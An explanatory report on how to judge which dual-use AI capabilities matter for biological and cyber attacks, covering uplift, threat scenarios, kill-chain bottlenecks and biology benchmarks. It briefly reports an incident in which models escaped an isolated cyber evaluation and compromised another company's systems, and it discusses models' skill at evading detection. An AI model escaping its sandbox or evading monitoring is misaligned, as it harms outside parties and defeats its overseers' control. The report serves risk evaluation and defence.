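# Judging which dual-use AI capabilities matter in real biology and cyber workflows

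## Why a test score does not show what a model makes possible

AI developers and government institutes test general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, for skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Most of those skills are also useful in ordinary science and security work. The tests produce scores, but a developer about to release a model, or an official deciding what safeguards to ask for, needs an estimate of who can now do what with the model and how much of that they could have done without it.

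*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own areas of expertise. The test involves no laboratory work, and Chan and colleagues warn that such results do not establish an ability to carry an experiment through from start to finish. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. This finding does not refute the test score, because the trial and the test measured different things, and any inference from one to the other needs a separate argument.

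### Terms

A dual-use capability is something a model can do that helps both legitimate work and misuse. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that the skill that lets an attacker find and exploit a software flaw also lets a defender find and patch it first.

A workflow is the ordered set of tasks that a person or group must complete to reach an outcome. Someone who wants to give a dinner for forty guests, for example, has to plan a menu, buy the food, find a kitchen, cook, and serve the food hot. A threat scenario describes a particular workflow by specifying an actor, a target or outcome, and a route between them. One example is a criminal group without skilled programmers using a model to break into hospital networks for ransom, whereas "AI could help hackers" is too general to qualify.

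Uplift is the improvement a model gives a specified actor over a baseline, which is what the same actor could achieve with existing tools and without that model. A cook already has cookbooks, videos and a search engine, so a chatbot's uplift is only what it adds to them. In a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Zhang and colleagues said it was unclear whether novices do better with models than with the internet alone, even as the models' benchmark results kept improving.

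Uplift depends on both the model and the actor using it. Chan and colleagues expect uplift in biology to vary with expertise, but not to rise or fall steadily from novice to expert. People with some university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A state programme may gain little relative to what it already has, but even a modest improvement could count for more in absolute terms because the programme has specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

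Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. Unlike uplift, it depends on how likely the actor is to attempt an attack and how bad the result would be, so a large uplift for people who would never attack anyone adds little risk.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compare it to what separates a Michelin-starred chef from the owner of a good recipe book. They reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. A lack of tacit knowledge, which analysts often cite to explain why chatbots have not turned novices into virologists, may therefore explain less than they suppose. This matters for forecasting because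 a newer model can give better advice even if novices' practical skills have not improved.

### From a score to an outcome

The argument from a test score to what a model makes possible links the score to a task, the task to a workflow, and the workflow to an outcome. A mapping writes out that argument so that someone else can check each link.

A test score supports a claim about a real task only if the test makes the same demands as the task, and tests tend to be tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as routine in the laboratory, and warns that benchmarks built on figures from scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. Cyber tests have a similar problem when they use capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a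 small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are designed to be solvable and entertaining. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore rejects treating puzzle scores as a direct measure of skill against real software, and recommends using them to compare one model with another or with human experts.

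Failure can be more informative than success. A model that cannot do an easy version of a task, or one necessary step of it, probably cannot do the whole task, provided that the evaluators gave it good tools and made a serious effort to get its best performance. Passing the easy version means only that evaluators can no longer use it to rule out the full task. In biology, this way of ruling out danger mostly no longer works. As early as January 2025, NIST noted that leading models often match human experts on tasks simpler than the misuse task, with some exceptions in computational design.

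To get from a task to a workflow, one has to know what the other steps are and whether the actor can manage them. NIST describes harm as the end of a "chain of tasks", only some of which benefit from what a model can do. A step whose cost or failure rate limits the whole workflow is a bottleneck, and improvement there is worth far more than improvement elsewhere. Take an invented workflow of five steps, in which a novice succeeds at four of them half the time and at the fifth one time in a hundred. If the steps are independent and the novice gets one attempt, the chance of finishing is

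0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

If a model raises the success rate on one of the easier steps from 50% to 100%, the chance of finishing doubles to 1 in 800. If it instead raises the success rate on the hard step from 1% to 50%, the chance of finishing rises to 1 in 32, fifty times the original chance. On a benchmark, the two gains would look almost the same, at 50 points and 49 points.

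The choice of test tasks matters because a high average score does not reduce uncertainty about steps that were not tested. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for models that use tools, adopts the principle that tasks should correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the results together bear on the whole pathway. Many test suites do not meet this standard. Meta acknowledges in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that its biological tests concentrate on knowledge and experimental design and do not cover every capability that could help in real use.

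Even if an actor could complete a workflow, harm follows only if they choose to attempt it and have the materials, and if the defences against it fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes one way to account for these conditions explicitly. Analysts break a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the size of the harm. They first estimate each from historical data, then use a structured procedure to ask specialists how much a given benchmark result should change each estimate. This still requires a judgement about what a score is worth, but critics can now see that judgement. It is unclear how well anyone can make it, and the Frontier Model Forum lists how to translate test performance into risk among its open questions.

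### Kinds of evidence

Knowledge questions, in which a model answers a prompt and an evaluator marks the answer, are usually the least like real work. In an agentic task, the model uses tools over many steps, for instance by writing and running code until something works. In a simulated environment, the model takes such steps in a setting that responds to them. One example is a cyber range, a mock computer network in which a model can attempt a multi-stage attack. Similar environments are starting to appear in biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation on an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, with harmless stand-in organisms, the model could carry out alone.

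Trials with people measure uplift directly by comparing participants who have the model with participants who do not. Incidents happen outside any test scenario, where the defences and the damage are real. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens with a July incident in which OpenAI's models got out of an isolated cyber evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

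The order is rough. A trial in which novices write a plan at their desks may be weaker evidence about laboratory work than a good simulation. Incidents are realistic but have no control group, so it is often hard to know what the attacker would have achieved without the model.

### What an evaluation should measure

CSIS offers a picture for all this. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. A ladder is what the actor has to climb with: expertise, money, equipment, access, staff. Every actor arrives with part of the ladder already built, and a model may add some of the missing rungs. The height of the gate stands for difficulty and has nothing to do with how bad the outcome would be. From this picture CSIS derives six things that a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure:

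1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and the resources that actor already has;
3. which bottleneck in the workflow the model eases or does away with;
4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or better hidden the activity becomes, or how much less skill it takes;
5. what people still have to do themselves, and which physical obstacles are left;
6. whether defenders could gain from the same skill.

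A benchmark score alone contributes to the third and fourth items at most. The list is a useful checklist for spotting what a published evaluation has left out, but it gives no units and no rule for weighing a gain in speed against a benefit to defenders.

CSIS likens its approach to the marginal-risk approach in NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary guideline mainly for companies that build models. NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before training. Each profile describes an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm. The developer then estimates each profile's likelihood and impact relative to the tools the actor already has, accounting for the barriers that remain. The January 2025 version emphasizes marginal risk more than the first did, and *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*,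 which announced this second draft, lists that change among the main revisions.

What a test score shows about a model's added risk depends on the baseline the developer picks. NIST counts existing AI models among the tools an actor already has, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any language model as its baseline. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer compared novices who planned a biological task with its new model, Beam, with novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group scored higher, but the study was too small for statistical significance, and the developer treats it as "one piece of evidence". This comparison helps assess whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk, but it cannot show how much either model adds to what novices can do with a search engine. If each new model is compared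 only with the latest rival, every release in a long series can look harmless even as novices become much more capable overall. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline without AI as well would show that cumulative increase.

### Why biology and cyber differ

An attack on a computer network happens on computers, where the model also runs, so evaluators can often test the real activity, or something close to it, from beginning to end. NIST describes tests in which a model looks for flaws in real code, or moves through a synthetic network while trying to avoid common defences, and a program can score many of these tests automatically. Persuading an employee to hand over a password is harder to test this way.

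In cyber workflows too, software can repeat a step quickly. If the step works 1% of the time, a hundred independent tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A low success rate in a test may therefore understate what an attacker could do with a copy of the target to practice on. Against a closely monitored system, the score may instead overstate what an attacker could do, as NIST observes, because the attempt may have to succeed the first time.

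Biological work eventually moves from the computer to the laboratory. NIST distinguishes technical barriers, such as tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, from operational barriers, such as equipment, materials, money and suppliers' checks on customers, and motivational barriers, such as fear of getting caught. A model may lower the technical barriers considerably, but its user would still need a laboratory. Safety also limits testing. Responsible evaluators will not have volunteers try to make a dangerous agent, so laboratory trials use harmless substitutes, and specialists judge how well the results apply to dangerous agents. Even with substitutes, a trial costs far more and takes far longer than a benchmark.

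The physical step also matters in legitimate research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins with only reasoning and code. But specialised models helped to select the candidates, and the evidence that proteins based on those designs attach to their targets came from laboratory tests with a partner, Onava. CSIS gives a similar case from August 2026. Researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. They had expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening.

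The difference between the fields is one of degree, and automation is reducing it. In experiments that Chan and colleagues review, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that successfully directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. Someone with access to such equipment can now replace some manual skill with written instructions, and a model's ability to write those instructions can be tested on a computer.

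## Define the threat scenario and find the steps that limit it

A mapping begins with a threat scenario specific enough to be proven wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives an example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000 to spend tries to make one of the biological agents that US law controls most strictly. The example assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so a model that gave them PhD-level advice on technique would be a cause for concern. A developer who adopts this scenario and adds a baseline knows what to test, and critics can challenge the assumption about laboratory technique.

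The right tests depend on the actor. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, compare a state programme, which might ask a model about cutting-edge techniques, with a small extremist cell, which would ask basic questions. They think earlier benchmarks paid too little attention to such cells. Low-skill groups are more likely than states to attempt an attack, they have more to gain from a model's help, and they could still do a lot of harm. Their questions would also look much like an honest beginner's, so it is hard to refuse one without refusing the other.

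For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers state which tools, skills and resources a successful attack requires, and how capable the attacker is. Attackers range from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, often state-backed teams that can stay inside a network for months.

One scenario rarely covers a whole field. The research group SaferAI, for example, models nine for cyber attacks, but a trial with people may test only one. The novice trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* concerned a single high-harm pathogen. The developer chose the pathogen and the novice actor to give the most convincing evidence to the widest audience, and warns that the result may not apply to other routes. The trial did not assess laboratory skill, access to materials, or whether the plans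 would have worked, so it provides evidence about only the planning part of one scenario.

### Dividing the route into steps

Security specialists already had ways to break an attack into steps before anyone worried about chatbots. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a study from Google DeepMind, use its seven stages:

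1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies possible targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious software or message.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker takes advantage of a flaw to gain a way in.
5. Installation: the attacker sets up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker directs the compromised machine from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing data.

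MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, is more detailed than the kill chain. It sorts attackers' observed behaviour into tactics (goals such as "Initial Access" or "Exfiltration") and techniques (specific methods of reaching a goal, such as "Spearphishing Attachment"). The kill chain shows the order in which steps have to happen, but ATT&CK is better for checking coverage because an evaluator can check which listed techniques a set of tests leaves out.

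The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a version of the chain adapted from the DeepMind study and finds that AI systems can now support attackers at several steps. How much this matters depends on which steps those are and whether the chain is complete. The kill chain ends inside the victim's network, but a thief who has copied a company's files still has to sell them. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, which studies how AI may change the volume of cyber attacks, therefore adds setting up infrastructure at the start and making money at the end.

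Biology has no single standard list of steps. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested models with questions covering five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. GovAI, a research institute, sorts the obstacles into three barriers. Such coarse divisions are easy to remember but group very different problems together.

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework goes much further down. Ackerman and colleagues divide an attack with a bacterial agent into categories, elements and tasks, and then attach to each task the questions that someone might ask to get it done. The forty-guest dinner from the previous section can stand in for their content:

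| Level | Number in the framework | Equivalent for the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 9 | Cook the food |
| Element | 27 | Prepare the main course |
| Task | 117 | Judge when the chicken is done |
| Query | 1,361 | How hot should the middle of a roast chicken be? |
| Prompt | Left for later papers | The exact words typed into the chatbot |

Ten biosecurity specialists reviewed the categories and elements and then proposed the tasks. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical training in biology wrote 2,991 queries, and the researchers cut these to 1,361. They dropped queries that a person could easily answer without AI, which builds a no-AI baseline into the benchmark.

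The specialists also labelled each task as essential or "preferred but not necessary", and as applying to every route or only to some. These labels are more useful for finding a bottleneck than the number of tasks, because an actor can skip a preferred task and avoid a route-specific one by taking another route. Ackerman and colleagues found so many loops and alternative routes that they called their structure a schema instead of the usual "biothreat chain".

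Grouping questions by task can reveal a worrying result that an overall score hides. If a model fails 75% of a benchmark's questions, its overall score looks reassuring, even if the 25% it answers correctly add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. A plain average over the framework's own queries would also mislead, because one category has 279 usable queries and another has 30. The larger category would count more than nine times as heavily, although the number of queries in a category does not show how hard it is.

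Ackerman and colleagues left tasks common to many kinds of terrorism out of their framework to keep it specific to biology. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but an attack can also fail at a generic step, and a model can help with that step. They also point out that, as far as they know, nobody who builds such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the task list is based on past cases and deduction. The threat models in *ABC-Bench* are similarly based on historical attempts at bioterrorism and on what new technology might allow.

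### Required steps and substitute routes

Once the steps are on paper, the next job is to work out how they combine. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use two rules for cyber attacks, and both apply more widely. If an attack needs every one of K steps, its chance of success is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K,

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If either of two independent routes will do, with chances a and b, the chance of getting past that point is

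1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

They apply this second formula to initial access, where an attacker may get in by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

Take an invented workflow with five required steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Change to the workflow | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Raise the first four steps to 1 | 10% |
| Raise the last step from 0.1 to 0.5 | 26% |
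| Add a second route past the last step, also at 0.1 | 9.8% |
| Have ten such routes in all | 34% |

As in the previous section's example, improving the weakest step helps far more than perfecting the others. Adding a substitute route for the last step, independent of the first and with the same 0.1 chance of success, raises the chance of completing that step to 0.19 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A model that pointed out this second route, without improving the actor's skills, would help almost as much as one that perfected all four other steps. With ten poor routes, the last step would no longer be much of a bottleneck. A test that measures performance only on the listed steps would miss this kind of help.

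When a model cannot do a step, evaluators can rule out the whole workflow only if that step has no substitute. Likewise, defenders cannot stop a workflow by blocking a step that has a substitute. In the example, blocking one of the two routes brings the chance of success back down to 5.2%, and an actor who knew only the other route would be unaffected.

Both formulas are easy to misuse. Two routes that each require a well-equipped laboratory are not independent, because an actor without a laboratory fails at both. Success at required steps can also be correlated. If half of would-be attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each of two steps, while the rest have a 10% chance at each, the average success rate is 50% per step. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true figure is 41%, because most people who pass the first step are skilled and therefore likely to pass the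 second. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores correlation between stages and uses the same chances for every type of actor, and they describe all their input values as illustrative. Defining the actor narrowly at the start removes some of this error.

Scoring rules can also hide a bottleneck, because a plan with one fatal omission can still earn a high mark if graders only add up points. In the Beam trial, graders marked each participant's plan as pass or fail on 14 indicators, which specialists had weighted by importance. The rubric partly reduces this risk because it scored steps in sequence as well as individually.

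### How Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks

A step can also limit a workflow by requiring a lot of resources. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in cyber attacks is that it could make work that used to take experts months much easier. To track this, they borrow the idea of an inflation index. They keep a basket of typical attacks, identify the stages that require the most resources, and test whether a model could reduce those requirements.

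To fill the basket, they started from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, in more than 20 countries, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They added investigations of real breaches by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, and a CSIS list of major incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages;
- malware, such as ransomware;
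- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which abuses the link between a website and its database;
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

The 12,000 records are better evidence than guesswork, but they show where attackers tried to use AI, which may not be where they were stuck, because people also ask chatbots for help with things they could have done themselves. One criterion for choosing the seven types was how likely AI was to help with them, so the selection probably overrepresents attacks that AI makes easier.

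To find the stages that take the most time and money, the team drew up candidates from Mandiant's data and then ran a survey. They picked thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, NotPetya, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage, assuming that a median-skilled Google security expert did the work without AI tools. They gave ranges instead of single figures and rated their confidence. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks, and one expert assessed each of the other six. Colleagues then reviewed the estimates.

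The researchers converted working days into money at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each stage's share of the total. The study's appendix defines a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of the estimated resources for the attack.

| Stage | Cases with a bottleneck here, of 13 | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
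| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The 10% rule for identifying bottlenecks is loose. There are seven stages, so if an attack's costs were spread evenly, each stage would account for about 14% and all seven would count as bottlenecks. Making a 10% stage free would cut the cost of the attack by only a tenth. Weaponization accounts for more than a third of the total, so it is much more reasonable to call it a bottleneck.

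Some of the estimates are also fragile. The average cost of actions on objectives was $525,000 with SolarWinds in the sample and $16,500 without it. An evaluator needs to measure both each step's cost and its chance of success, because a step can be cheap to attempt but usually fail, like the last step in the invented workflow.

After identifying the bottlenecks, the researchers wanted tests to measure how much a model eases each one. They proposed measuring how long the task takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. These figures would feed into a "cost differential score", which would be higher for models that could do more to change the economics of an attack.

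The study reports how many challenges a model solved and includes a heat map of potential savings across the stages, but it does not publish such a score for any model. The challenges were 50 capture-the-flag puzzles from Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models could not have seen them in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both trivial puzzles, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones, and one of the twelve hard ones. It had 30 turns per puzzle, with one command per turn, and it often failed because it made simple syntax errors or fell back on generic strategies. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

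That conclusion applies to an early-2025 model under a tight limit on commands, and we can infer very little from it about later models. The method remains more useful than the result, although it still lacks a step for converting a solve rate into money saved.

Gemini did best on operational security, the work of avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, DeepMind's summary of the work, stress that existing tests often overlook evasion and persistence, areas where AI could be particularly effective. The study ties these skills mainly to installation and to command and control, the two stages that took the smallest shares of resources in the expert survey. Going by the survey,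 help with these stages would save an attacker little money, but it might greatly reduce the chance of getting caught, which a cost estimate does not capture.

Few others have tried anything as thorough. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still lists the analysis of capability bottlenecks among the groundwork the field needs. It also calls for histories of past operations that trace how particular capabilities led to particular effects.

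### When help at a bottleneck leads to more attacks

DeepMind's method estimates what could make an attack cheaper. The Golden Gate Institute takes up the separate question of whether there would then be more attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000.

It might be a rate-limiting step, which is a step that gets much harder the more often attackers do it, for instance because they run out of vulnerable companies. Or it might be a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police action or retaliation. From this the institute derives three conditions. An advance in AI will significantly raise the rate of attacks if

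1. it helps with every rate-limiting step;
2. no important thermostatic effect is at work;
3. it does not help defenders to the same degree.

The word "every" in the first condition is the main difference from the five-step example, where improving any step raised the chance of success at least slightly. Volume is limited by the step with the lowest capacity. For example, a gang might be able to research 1,000 victims a week, break into 200 and negotiate with 50. A model that automates the research leaves the gang at 50 victims a week, while one that automates the negotiation raises that to 200, at which point breaking in becomes the limit.

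The institute therefore expects little growth in crude denial-of-service attacks, because attackers would still run short of easily compromised machines and profitable, unprotected victims. It expects more scams that require long conversations with many individual victims, because AI agents can do both the research and the talking. Scams aimed at a few wealthy people may not increase, because the number of such targets is limited.

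These forecasts are informed judgement rather than conclusions from incident data, and the institute acknowledges that DeepMind's analysis is far more comprehensive and detailed than its own. It criticises the DeepMind study for leaving out how attack and defence adjust to each other, and "softer" skills such as money laundering. Both criticisms are fair. The kill chain has no stage for money laundering, so a test suite built on it won't measure whether a model can help with that.

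The conditions describe when a large increase in attacks is likely. A smaller or temporary increase could happen without them, so they should not serve as a safety test. Police forces and software vendors react slowly, and attacks could surge for months before any thermostatic effect brought them back down. The model also explains rates of attack, so it suits crimes that happen thousands of times a year and is much less useful for assessing a single catastrophic attack.

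### Starting from the outcome

All these methods assume that evaluators can describe the route in advance. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, doubt that describing a route is the best place to start in biology. They mainly study models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, rather than chatbots. They begin with the most severe outcomes, above all pandemics, and ask which model capabilities could make them easier to cause. To find candidates, they take categories of laboratory research that scientists and US officials had already marked as needing special review, and match each with things that AI models can do or may soon do. In May 2025 they considered only one of their examples fully realised and validated in the laboratory.

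They argue that evaluators should assess capabilities instead of specific pathogens or threat scenarios. Most of their evidence concerns lists of pathogens. These lists give clear rules but become outdated quickly, and biologists can now move traits from one organism to another, so evaluators learn less from an organism's name than they once did. Their main argument against scenarios is an older conclusion from a National Academies panel that predicting exactly how future terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology is futile.

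The outcome-first method also covers accidents, which most threat scenarios leave out because they are built around a malicious actor. A well-meaning researcher can cause an accident with the same capability that a terrorist would misuse. An earlier version of the work, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), calls for assessing whether a model makes severe harm more likely "regardless of human intent".

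Assessors need to specify an actor to have a baseline, and a route to tell whether a capability eases a bottleneck. A design tool might greatly help a national laboratory but be useless to a novice who could not make what it designs. Pannu and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that a capability's danger depends on what it could do in combination with others, since judging a combination requires thinking about a route.

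The two approaches are complementary. Starting from outcomes is a good way to decide which capabilities to test, and a scenario is then necessary to judge what a positive result means. How much weight each deserves depends partly on whether AI opens up new routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claims by August 2025 that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes, and it treats their role mainly as help with steps on existing ones. If models start suggesting new routes, lists of known steps will leave out more of the possible routes.

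### Are the biological scenarios too speculative?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the public evidence for the claims that chatbots help people plan biological attacks by giving them information, and that specialised biological models help people create harmful agents. The research on both claims was new, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness.

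Peppin and colleagues examined four chatbot studies. One had no comparison with the internet, and two found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, by Anthropic, reported minor uplift but did not give full details. The same contractor took part in three of the four. More seriously, the studies tested the beginning of a workflow, while the public debate was about its end. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information with any later step.

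They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that dismissing future risk would be irresponsible. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, and to compare models with existing tools.

Others interpret some of the same evidence differently. In OpenAI's trial, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, but the differences were not statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues count this as a finding of no significant uplift, while Pannu and colleagues see a hint that better models might help. A small trial cannot settle which reading is right. The evidence in the review also comes from models from 2024 and earlier, so it is not reassuring about current ones. By August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* had contrasted a similarly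 reassuring review with a finding that recent models can give significant guidance to motivated actors.

The criticism of method has held up better, and explicit scenarios answer part of it. The STREAM wording states an assumption about laboratory technique that a trial with harmless substitutes can test. The task labels in the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework cover operations as well as science and record which tasks an attacker could skip, so they provide part of the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues wanted.

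A detailed scenario is still a hypothesis, and the detail can make it look better supported than it is. In cyber security, the DeepMind team could check its list of steps against thousands of records and thirteen well-documented attacks. Biological attacks are rare and evaluators cannot rehearse them, so the links between steps will continue to rest largely on expert opinion. Ackerman and colleagues release their ordered list of 117 tasks only to vetted users, because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents most critics from checking the most important part of the scenario.

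## Choose biology tests that match the steps

Evaluators can then look for a test of each step. Biology has many tests, but they are concentrated on the steps that are easiest to turn into questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025, for the research organisation Epoch AI) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological testing. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common public sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

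### Three sets of questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has the simplest format, multiple-choice questions with four options. A model's score is the share it gets right, so guessing earns about 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, and Epoch counts 1,273 in the biology part. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

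Because the questions are public, Li and colleagues left out the most dangerous knowledge and asked about facts that come before it, are closely related to it or form one component of it. The score is therefore a proxy, and it works only if models that know these facts also tend to know what was left out. The biology questions run from the first idea through design, building and testing to release, but those on release cover only historical cases.

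Li and colleagues also wanted their measure to show whether a developer had removed hazardous knowledge from a model. A test of isolated facts suits that purpose. As with the easy versions of tasks in the first section, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg use data from a separate 2025 study to compare models with humans on the biology part.

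LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to a biologist's daily work. The model gets material such as a figure from a paper, a DNA sequence or a laboratory procedure with a mistake in it, and answers a multiple-choice question. The score is again the share of correct answers, and it is compared with the score of human experts. The questions cover planning and design and, through the faulty procedures, advice on laboratory work. FutureHouse built the test to find out whether AI systems make useful research assistants, so it doesn't focus specifically on dangerous skills.

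Models have since approached the top score or passed the human score on several parts of LAB-Bench, so *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder successor with 1,912 tasks. Models have to write their answers instead of choosing from a list, and often have to find the source material themselves. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task.

One part of the new test asks models questions about scientific figures when they have only the figure, when they have the whole paper, and when they have neither and must find the paper first. Models did very well with only the figure, worse with the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper. An evaluator who gave models only the figure would have overestimated how much they could help someone who did not already know where to look.

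Laurent and colleagues also found that the average score for DNA sequence tasks hid a weak step. Models handled the overall properties of a sequence well but often made mistakes when they had to find or change an exact stretch of it. Only 14 tasks, the most demanding ones, require the model to write a complete plan for a routine piece of genetic engineering, which software then checks from start to finish. The study compares models with one another and with their results on the older test, but not with people.

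The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. Each question describes a practical problem, often with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit. The comparison group is the virologists from the first section, who averaged 22.1% in their own specialities with internet access. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material and covers only one stage, written advice during laboratory work.

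The all-or-nothing rule makes guessing almost useless, but it also magnifies differences in accuracy. On a hypothetical question with six statements, a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An expert who judges each one correctly 77% of the time gets it right 21% of the time (0.77⁶). The model's score is two and a half times the expert's, although its accuracy on each statement is only 13 percentage points higher.

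### Why Epoch puts more weight on the virology test

Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Its questions test tacit knowledge that matters for working with animal viruses, and the question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. The errors in its faulty procedures are artificial, and it is unclear how closely they resemble the errors people really make. A malicious actor could also download the correct version of a procedure. Ho and Berg thought many of the WMDP questions were like those in a science quiz.

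This ranking is convincing, but the VCT tests only part of what people mean by tacit knowledge. It covers unpublished know-how that an expert can write down as a question with an answer key. Ho and Berg distinguish this from "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing experiments, which multiple-choice tests generally do not measure.

The other large gap they identify is access to infrastructure, since a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Existing evaluations cover this marginally at best, for instance by having someone plan how to obtain equipment.

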